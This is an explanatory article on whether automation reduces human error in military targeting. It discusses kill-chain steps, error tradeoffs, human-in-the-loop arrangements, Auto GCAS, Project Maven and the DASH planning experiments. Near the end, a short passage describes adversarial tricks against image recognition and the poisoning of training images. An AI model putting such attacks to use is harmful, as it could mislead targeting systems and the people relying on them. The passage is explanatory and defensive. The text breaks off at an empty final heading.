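# Automation and human error in military decisions

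## What counts as human error, and what does automation take over?

Automation in military decisions means having machines do some of the work people used to do in finding, identifying and attacking targets. It ranges from radars that pick out aircraft by themselves, through software that ranks possible targets for a staff officer, to missiles that select their own targets. Automatic air-defence systems, which respond to an incoming missile faster than a person can, had been in service for over twenty years by 2022, and by one estimate 89 countries had them (UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, *Automation in Military Operations*, 2022). More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) has extended automation to the earlier steps of sorting through data and proposing targets.

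Militaries automate to act faster, to keep their people out of danger, and in the hope of making fewer mistakes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gave reasonable grounds for that last hope, noting that autopilots have made flying safer and that human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. But he also described automated systems as brittle, because they do exactly what they were programmed to do, even when the situation has changed and any sensible person would stop. Whether automation reduces error in war depends on which of these effects is larger, and on what counts as an error.

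### One radar contact

Take an invented case. A radar guarding an air base picks up an aircraft 80 kilometres away and closing. Nobody was expecting it.

*Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force wrote it largely for air strikes, but it fits the radar contact well enough.

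*Find* is the moment when a radar echo becomes a contact on somebody's screen. *Fix* means establishing where the contact is and what it is. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the contact is friend, foe or neutral; what type of aircraft it is; and, where possible, what it intends, which the crew may have to judge from its course. Here the crew send a coded radio query that a friendly military aircraft should answer automatically, and no answer comes. The contact could be an enemy bomber, an airliner, which lacks the military codes, or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. It is also losing height, which could mean an attack or engine trouble.

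The crew then *track* it, keeping it in continuous view; if they lose it, they may have to identify it again. In the *target* step they check the rules of engagement (the orders on when they may use force), choose a weapon and get approval to use it. In the *engage* step they confirm that the contact is hostile and fire. Afterwards they *assess* whether the missile hit, and may also learn what it hit.

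Mistakes can enter at any step and carry forward. If the crew mislabel the aircraft as a hostile bomber at the fix step, the approving officer may then reason faultlessly from a false identification.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the crew fire and the contact was an airliner, the error is a false engagement, an attack on something that nobody should have attacked. A false engagement is also fratricide if the victims are the crew's own or allied forces. Holding fire when the contact was a bomber is a missed threat.

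A crew can always reduce false engagements by accepting more missed threats, or the reverse. Suppose the crew scores every contact from 0 to 100 for how hostile it looks, and 20 of the 1,000 contacts in a month are hostile. Firing at everything above 50 might stop 18 of the 20 but also hit 30 harmless aircraft. Raising the threshold to 80 might cut false engagements from 30 to 4 but increase missed threats from 2 to 8. These numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoff. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some harmless aircraft look more hostile than some attackers. Better information, from a sharper radar or another minute to look, can reduce both at once. A report that a new system cut false engagements therefore means little unless it also gives the change in missed threats.

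Where should the threshold sit? Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *M* the harm of missing a real threat and *F* the harm of a false engagement. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*, and firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Firing is the less costly choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If shooting a harmless contact is as bad as missing a threat, the crew should fire when the probability of a threat is above 50%. If missing a threat is nine times worse, they should fire above 10%, and most of the contacts they shoot at near that threshold will be harmless. Commanders have less freedom than this calculation implies, because they must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement whatever the result. But choosing a threshold still involves judging how much different people's deaths count, and a machine with a built-in threshold has that judgement built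 in too.

Armed forces change the threshold for firing by order. Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight* explains the NATO codes for these orders. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets confirmed as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only when under attack or on a formal order. The commander responsible for air defence across the area sets the code and can delegate that authority, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025). An operator who shoots at an airliner that does not respond may therefore have done what the order allowed, if the code was weapons free.

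A human error is an action or omission that departs from what the person intended, or from what they should have done given the information they had. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether someone made an error. A crew can shoot down an airliner without making an error if everything they could reasonably have known pointed to an attack. A crew that skips half its checks has still made an error if the aircraft it shoots down turns out to be a bomber.

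### What a machine can take over

The usual definition of automation, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003) adopted for American aviation, is a device or system independently doing a job that a human used to do. That leaves open how much of the job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the answer that most later work has built on. They separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. At each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues held, automation can run from fully manual to fully automatic. For the radar contact that might look like this:

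| Stage | By hand | Shared | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | An operator steers the radar and watches for echoes | The radar highlights echoes for the operator to check | The radar searches and starts tracks by itself |
| Analysing it | The operator works out identity from speed, height and radio replies | Software suggests "probably hostile" | Software assigns the identity |
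| Choosing | An officer decides whether to fire | Software recommends a shot and the officer accepts or refuses | Software decides to fire |
| Acting | The crew aim and launch | The crew launch and the missile guides itself | The system launches and guides |

The columns are only three points on a range. For example, software that will fire in twenty seconds unless somebody stops it falls between a recommendation and a fully automatic decision. A system can also be far to the right in one row and far to the left in another, so asking "how automated is it?" rarely gets a useful answer.

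Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to choose the level of automation for each stage by first considering its effect on the remaining people's workload, skills, awareness of the situation, and complacency (checking the machine less than they should). The officer in the table's left column judges an aircraft, while the officer in the middle column judges a recommendation about an aircraft. The latter can go wrong by following bad advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (algorithm aversion).

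### In, on and out of the loop

Military and diplomatic debates mostly use coarser terms, which describe the human's role when the machine acts. Scharre defined three arrangements. With a human *in the loop*, the machine does a task, then stops and waits for approval. With a human *on the loop*, it continues unless a supervisor stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can watch it and step in if it fails. Scharre's example of the last is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after returning.

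For his purposes, the three differ in how long a failing system can run before somebody corrects it. The damage it can do depends on that time and on how dangerous its task is. If a faulty battery launches a missile every fifteen seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to notice, understand and stop the fault, four missiles will have been launched. If each launch needs approval, the same fault kills nobody unless a person approves a bad shot. The human in the loop is therefore a fail-safe in principle, but how well it works depends on the human.

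US policy uses related categories. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rulebook for autonomy in weapons, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates this with "human out of the loop" and distinguishes it from human-supervised weapons ("on the loop") and semi-autonomous ones ("in the loop"). The loop terms match the directive's categories only roughly. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" selected by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks, even if the operator did not pick each tank. If the formation scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive, it is unclear whether they may pursue the tanks individually.

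Inspecting a weapon does not always show which category it belongs to. Just Security describes the Altius drone, which can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each engagement. The same drone could operate under any of the three arrangements, depending on what its owners permit.

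Some writers would drop the loop terms altogether. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, argued that these terms imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that what matters is the human judgement behind the decision to use force, before anyone launches the weapon. This argument has some merit. Britain's Brimstone missile, first used in combat in 2009, can search a set area for vehicles and strike what it finds, as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes. But the loop terms are useful in practice because they draw attention to whether anyone can still stop the weapon.

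Today it is harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend while a person keeps the formal decision. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gave the conventional view that a system that detects and classifies a target, then leaves an operator to decide whether to attack, is not autonomous as such, though some of its functions are. Of the four stages, the software has taken over much of the gathering and analysing, and perhaps some of the choosing. The US government relies on this distinction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported.

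Hegseth's statement can be true even when software decides which few of thousands of contacts a human considers. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore proposes treating the targeting software itself as a weapon system. A House committee's defence bill for 2027 would similarly extend Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (2026). For the study of error, the software's legal classification matters less than the stage at which the mistake arose and whether anyone at a later stage could have caught it.

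### Whose error?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a decision he made in August 2009 as leader of a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The platoon's snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, its machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, and he still writes that he "got it wrong".

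Ramos took responsibility for the result, as officers do, but that does not settle whether he made an error. By his own account, every input he had pointed the same way. One could equally attribute the error to the observers who reported enemy movement, or to whatever arrangement left a platoon leader unable to check their report against a reliable picture of where everyone was. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he argues strongly that a machine should not make the decision. If he is right about the software, part of the failure lay in the information, and "human error" describes only where that failure became visible.

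The same difficulty arises with the radar crew. If the operator clicks on the wrong one of two contacts and the missile is fired at an airliner, an inquiry could stop at the operator's slip. It could also go on to find that the designer gave both contacts the same symbol, that the commander had ordered weapons free near a civil air route, and that the crew were in their fourteenth hour on shift. The click would still be an error, but these findings change what would prevent the next one, since a replacement operator would face the same screen under the same orders.

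Official language tends to hide that software errors are also human errors, since people write the software. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon's original 2012 directive listed human error, human-machine interaction failures and software coding errors as separate items among the causes of failure. "Human error" on that list means something like error by the people nearest the weapon, and a military that counts this way can lower its count of human errors by moving people further from the weapon.

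### Rates and totals

Automation can lower the error rate and still increase the number of errors, because it lets people make more decisions. For example, a targeting staff that makes 100 decisions with a 10% error rate makes 10 errors. If new software halves the error rate to 5% but lets the same staff make 1,000 decisions, they make 50 errors, five times as many as before.

The total number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of decisions, so to keep the total level, the rate has to fall by the same factor as the volume rises. In the example, it would have to fall to 1%. GZERO Media (2026), citing the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, put the capacity of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, at about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 after. If every one of those targets led to a decision, the error rate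 would have to drop by four-fifths to keep the daily number of errors the same. Processing a target falls well short of striking it, but US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). At that pace, even a 2% error rate (a figure chosen only for illustration) would mean 20 wrong strikes in a day.

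The total number of errors may not be the only number that matters, because the staff in the example also went from 90 correct decisions to 950. The software may have been worth having if the extra correct decisions stopped attacks that would have killed more people than the 40 additional errors did, but probably not if they went on marginal targets that nobody would have bothered with before. Neither the error rate nor the total number of errors is enough to tell which of these happened.

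A third count sorts errors by who made them, and it is the easiest to misread. If the air-defence battery fires by itself, operator errors in firing fall to zero because no operator fires. When it shoots down an airliner by mistake, the error is recorded as a malfunction, a design fault, or the fault of the commander who switched it on.

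## Where has automation reduced error?

The case for automation starts with the errors people make without it. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops hit their intended targets but had mistaken civilians for fighters. In the major combat phase in Iraq in 2003, fratricide caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%.

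### How people err unaided

In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province, Afghanistan, saw four figures digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the figures wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four, aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it.

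The soldiers expected an attack, and they read every ambiguous sign as part of one. In another of CNA's cases, expectation also misled the pilots of two US A-10 aircraft near Basra in 2003. They noticed something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panel that marks friendly vehicles. It was, but when they asked their controller, they were wrongly told that there were no friendly forces nearby. So they decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and killed a British soldier.

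The best-known case of this kind is the shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, recounts it in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). US F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone with help from a radar plane. One person on the radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s did not know. The F-15 pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation listed 130 contributing human errors.

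These figures are a poor standard for judging machines. CNA's percentages are shares of casualties, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of times US troops had to decide whether a stranger was a threat. The fratricide share also depends on how many casualties the enemy causes. If Iraqi forces had caused 300 US casualties instead of 90, the same 19 fratricide casualties would have made up 6% of the total, even though US troops would have made just as many mistakes. The figures also leave out missed threats. The count of 130 errors behind the Black Hawk shootdown mostly reflects how finely the investigators divided up a single event.

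The human baseline already includes some machine error. In one of CNA's fratricide cases from 2003, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile and then fired automatically.

CNA cites one comparison of rates, from Afghanistan, where drones had civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. CNA blamed a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and units that had grown lax about targeting procedures because they believed the drone was precise. People fly these drones by remote control, so the comparison doesn't test automation, but it is a reason not to infer an error rate from the quality of the equipment.

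### Why machines might err less

A machine does not get tired or frightened, or need the half-second or so a person takes to see a problem and react. Cummings adds that people under time pressure tend to ignore some of the relevant evidence. In the Technology and Society essay, she compares a pilot with the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a building over 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of metres. She judged that, against fixed, well-mapped targets, such missiles are far more accurate than pilots and go wrong only when somebody picks the wrong target or enters it incorrectly.

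Satellite guidance removed most of the error in aiming bombs, but it did not reduce errors in choosing targets. In May 1999 a US aircraft using satellite guidance bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process had not caught the mistake.

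Robots might also reduce errors made in self-defence, because they can wait longer before firing. The soldiers in Kunar fired because they thought they were about to come under attack, and they might have been killed if they had waited to be sure. Suppose it is better to fire only when the probability of a threat exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of killing a bystander and *M* is the harm of missing a threat. Replacing the soldier with a robot makes *M* much smaller, which raises the threshold. If killing a bystander is 99 times worse than losing the robot, the robot should hold fire until it is 99% sure that it faces a threat.

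This advantage is real, but it comes from moving people out of danger. A remotely controlled gun has it too, while an autonomous gun that guards a platoon does not, because the soldiers' lives are still at stake. Fear also explains only some of the mistakes. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone crew flying by remote control were neither in danger nor short of time. They followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, by which point, according to CNA, the vehicles had moved to about 12 kilometres from US forces. Image analysts told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never learned of it. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

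CNA argues that people judge better before the shooting starts. From 2009, under General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan moved some of this judgment to the planning stage. Planners considered the risks to civilians and placed snipers where they might make an air strike unnecessary. They also used surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like, so that troops would be less likely to mistake farming for an ambush. The force went on to cause fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent harm to its missions and no rise in its own casualties.

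Automation could extend the benefits of early planning. If a commander decides in advance where a weapon may operate and what it may attack, nobody has to decide under fire. CNA also suggested using machine learning to study normal patterns of life and predict a strike's indirect damage, such as a broken water main. The results from Afghanistan support automation only indirectly. They came from people planning better while training, orders and the commander's priorities were also changing, so they show the value of deciding early but not of having a machine carry out the decision.

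### Pulling up before the ground

The clearest success is a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. Pilots at high speed can lose track of which way is up, fixate on a target, or black out under acceleration. *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports that such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

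Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots could not respond to an alarm, and conscious pilots got so many early warnings that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the jet on a digital terrain map, and continually calculates the path the jet would take if it started to recover immediately. When that path touches the highest ground ahead, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity until the jet is clear, and then returns control to the pilot.

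The hard part was deciding how long the system should wait before acting. In test flights, pilots did not like to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore had the system act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, too late for a pilot to recover unaided. A healthy pilot would nearly always have pulled up by then, so the pilot of a jet that is still diving is almost certainly not in control. Waiting this long prevents most false alarms and still leaves the system time to avoid the crash. A radar crew deciding whether an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner cannot rely on waiting in this way, because the contact may look just as ambiguous when it arrives overhead.

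*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists design rules under the headings "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn off the whole system, which uses no machine learning.

The developers also tested it on 103 flights, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command. If the recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 550 (a 95% upper bound, calculated as roughly 3/*n* for *n* trials without a failure).

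In May 2016 a foreign student pilot blacked out in his F-16 while following his instructor through a turn over the south-western United States. Thuloweit reported in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the pilot remembered waking to his instructor repeating "recover" and seeing the ground coming up fast. By then the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had already begun to roll it upright.

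Lockheed Martin says the ground collision avoidance system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's head in Israel said it had saved at least that many when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gave the same count three years earlier, so either saves have become rare or the published tally is out of date.

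Whether an incident counts as a save is also partly a matter of opinion, because somebody has to judge what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving the F-22, whose version of the software uses a fixed minimum altitude. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up manually.

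The F-16 saves are more convincing, because the system waits until a pilot could no longer recover alone. A fall in crashes per flight hour would be better evidence. It would also test the 98% figure that the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives for the share of these F-16 deaths the system can prevent. Total errors should fall too, since air forces have no obvious reason to fly many more low passes just because their jets have Auto GCAS. The US Navy evidently finds the record persuasive. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

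### Landing drones and steering them to the target

Landing a large drone by hand is awkward because the pilot sits in a ground station and sees the runway through a camera. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 Reaper, developed software that lets the drone take off and land by itself. The company told Rees (2012, *Predator B Demonstrates Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability*) that the drone had made 106 automatic landings with "no issues" by September 2012. It expected the software to reduce landing accidents.

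That may well be right, but 106 landings are few. By the same 3/*n* rule, they are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 35, which would be far too high for an aircraft that lands every day. The manufacturer also ran these landings as a demonstration. Operational test pilots first tried the software in February 2021, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (Rio Rosado, 2021, *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test*). To show that the software reduces error, one would want to compare accidents per landing with and without it, on the same drone and in similar weather.

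The Air Force now trains student crews to use the automatic system by satellite link, although it still requires a human crew for safety, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. Besides its safety benefits, the change means a Reaper no longer needs a separate crew near the runway to launch and recover it.

Other automation on the same drone has gone wrong on the runway. In August 2023 a Reaper touched down normally under manual control, and the pilot moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds later the ground station lost its link to the drone. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the lost-link software then set the engine to full power for another landing attempt, even though the pilot's throttle was still at idle. Climbing away is presumably a sensible default for a drone that loses contact in the air, but this one had already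 landed and was slowing down. The accident cost $21.5 million.

Software also steers attack drones over the last stretch to a target. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, describe autonomous drones as a key part of Ukraine's war strategy. In the simpler form of this automation, called terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on a video feed and the software holds the drone on course, so it can still arrive if jamming cuts the radio link. This should reduce misses, but it doesn't prevent the pilot from choosing the wrong target. A strike on an ambulance would still count as a hit, so even a large rise in the hit rate would be evidence only of better steering.

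### Planning an air battle

The US Air Force tested automated planning tools in three 2025 experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams built the tools for battle managers, who decide which aircraft and weapons to send where. The Air Force reported that in the first experiment, the tools made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

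The second task was to choose weapons and aircraft for a given set of targets. According to a general involved, cited in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Their faults were subtle, such as using the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a human checker would find them harder to catch than obvious errors.

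The official account was more positive. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The two accounts are compatible, since human plans have faults too. Henley also reported that two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. A person spending one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output.

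In the DASH-3 experiment, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The AI systems produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

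That gap might be smaller in a real headquarters. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training, put the operators under time pressure, and given them about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing text so that its software could read them. The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, compared with the performance of people in general.

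The test also had gaps. The simulation did not fully model weather, even though weather had caused some of the errors in DASH-2, so staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. Drawing up a plan is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force could carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Even so, the fall in unworkable plans from 52% to 3% is large, and unfair conditions probably do not explain all of it. People forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure, an error that software does not make. Staff in real battles would also face unfamiliar problems and have too little time.

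A lower rate of bad plans can still mean more bad plans in total. The share of bad plans fell about seventeen-fold, but in DASH-2 the machines had generated 30 times as many options as people did. Purely as an illustration, combining the two results would give 52 bad plans among 100 human ones and 90 among 3,000 machine ones. A bad plan does no harm until somebody adopts it, so much depends on how staff choose from the list. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation to build on. The most informative test of that use compares people who have the tool with people who do not, as the final demonstrations in DASH-2 did.

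### What the successes have in common

Auto GCAS has one narrow task, which is to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. Everyone agrees on that goal, and the computer can work out how to achieve it from a map and the laws of motion. In the situations it handles, a pilot would have too little time to act or would be unconscious. The developers could also repeat those situations in test flights as often as they liked before relying on the system.

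Automatic landing has most of these features, and the main one it lacks is published proof. The DASH tools have fewer. Speed matters there too, but the graders had to judge whether a plan was workable, and each team had only weeks to build its tool, so the reported gains deserve less confidence.

Deciding whom to attack is even less like the tasks where automation has reduced error. The evidence is often incomplete, the enemy is trying to deceive, and the right answer may stay disputed even after an inquiry. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks lethal autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude or open ocean, but he rejects them for close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. CNA similarly proposed starting with easier settings, including air defence and underwater warfare, though it warned that fratricide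 remains a danger in air defence.

### Does AI help people decide whom to shoot?

Recognising objects looks like a narrow task at which a machine could help with these decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested this in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a study funded by the Australian Army. In it, 81 trainee officers played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached with either a weapon or a harmless camera or phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of a commercial AI system that identifies objects, and some of the labels were wrong.

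The labels made no statistically significant difference. The trainees decided correctly 77.6% of the time, and 69.4% in a second round with darker, blurrier footage, according to the fuller account by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. In one set of clips, the object a man carried mattered most. For clear footage with a wrong label, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate a 94% chance of a correct decision when a man in uniform carried a rifle, and 32% when he carried an oddly shaped camera. A label should prevent this kind of mistake, but the trainees relied on what they saw. They mostly remained confident even when wrong.

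The experiment's design may have weakened the labels' effect. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many stopped trusting them after the first error. Twenty seconds is also a long time to look at one person. The study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. In the blurred footage, the model's estimate for a man in uniform with a rifle was 90% correct answers with an accurate label and 70% with no label, and even this 20-point difference was not statistically significant.

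The experiment shows that good object recognition alone is no reason to assume a benefit, though it does not show that such software is useless. Even a clear success would have been narrower than the word "ethical" suggests, because the researchers defined the correct choice as the one that the law and the rules of engagement required. The label "rifle" helps with that choice, but civilians in the scenario also carried weapons, and the gunner still had to judge whether the man meant to use his.

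Cummings argues that before a force uses an autonomous weapon against moving or unexpected targets, the weapon's makers and buyers should have to show that it identifies such targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She also argues that there would be an obligation to use any weapon that passed this test. CNA likewise wants states to compare rates of mistaken attack for autonomous and other weapons, and it suggests that if the autonomous weapon's rate is lower, the law of war might require using it as a precaution. Both tests require a human error rate per decision, so armed forces would have to start recording the occasions when their troops held fire as well as those when they shot.

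## What errors come from the machine and its design?

Cummings's test requires a weapon to identify targets better than people do, but it measures the weapon only under test conditions. A weapon that passes may still fail in other conditions, and some of its failures have no close human equivalent.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Engineers give object-recognition software thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts the software's internal settings until its labels match the engineers' labels. Nobody specifies what a tank looks like, so the software may come to depend on something that happened to appear alongside tanks in the images, such as sand. If a tank is standing in snow, that cue is missing, but the software will still assign a label and may give a wrong one a high confidence score.

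Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argued in 2026 that such failures are harder to predict than those of older military software, which follows rules that engineers can read. But older software also fails when its designers' assumptions don't hold. In 2003, Patriot batteries mistook allied jets for missiles. The US Army had prepared the batteries for heavy missile attacks that never came, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

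The best-documented case of learned recognition is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System. It began in 2017 with software that found objects in drone video. The first version processed each frame separately, so its labels flickered and distracted analysts in Somalia, who soon stopped using them, as the reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Later, during a live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom analysts had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book.

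Another account of those early months, Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, put the software's accuracy at about 80% after a week of combat trials. Both figures could be right. In an invented example, the software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military, and labels 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 40 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones as military, so 83% of the vehicles it flags are civilian even though it is 80% accurate. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide the errors that matter most for targeting.

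The same caution applies to the figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to a summary of that reporting, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Maven's error rate was therefore about two and a half times the analysts' rate. It did even worse outside deserts, which dominated its training images.

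Those figures describe software that is now more than two years old, and engineers have retrained Maven before. Manson said in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US forces gathered new satellite images, including some of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day. Engineers can therefore fix this kind of failure quickly if someone notices it and can collect new examples. The risk is greatest in the first days of a war, before anyone has done so.

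More recent official accounts of Maven have emphasised speed. In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, said that one targeting cell had cut the time its work took from hours to minutes in an exercise, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Accuracy could have risen or fallen as the work got faster. The agency has also set criteria for accuracy and reliability and has accredited two AI models under those criteria, including one of Maven's, according to MeriTalk.

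In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), the agency's former director for analysis, considers the technology mature for detecting changes and tracking objects across wide areas, but she considers targeting harder. An analyst may only need to know that something is a tank, but a targeting officer may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, and the enemy keeps modifying both. Recognition aboard small drones has also lagged. Manson reported that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make them lose track of a ship.

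### Deception

An enemy can cause recognition failures on purpose. Camouflage and decoys have always fooled people, but changes a person would hardly notice can fool machines. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and image-recognition software classified it, with high confidence, as a speed-limit sign. The software responds to numerical patterns in the image, so an attacker with a copy of the software can try thousands of small alterations until one changes the label.

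Fooling software this way is harder in a war, because the attacker may not have a copy of it and the altered object has to work from different distances and angles. The tape experiment is good evidence that the weakness exists, but it is little help in estimating how often an enemy could use it. A person looking at the same image would probably still see a stop sign, which is one reason to keep a human check.

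A human check is less useful against data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training images. Software trained on such images might consistently label a certain kind of civilian van as a military vehicle. It would be working as trained, so the operator would see no sign of a fault. Testing might not reveal the problem either if the test images came from the same corrupted collection.

### Wrong data that looks current

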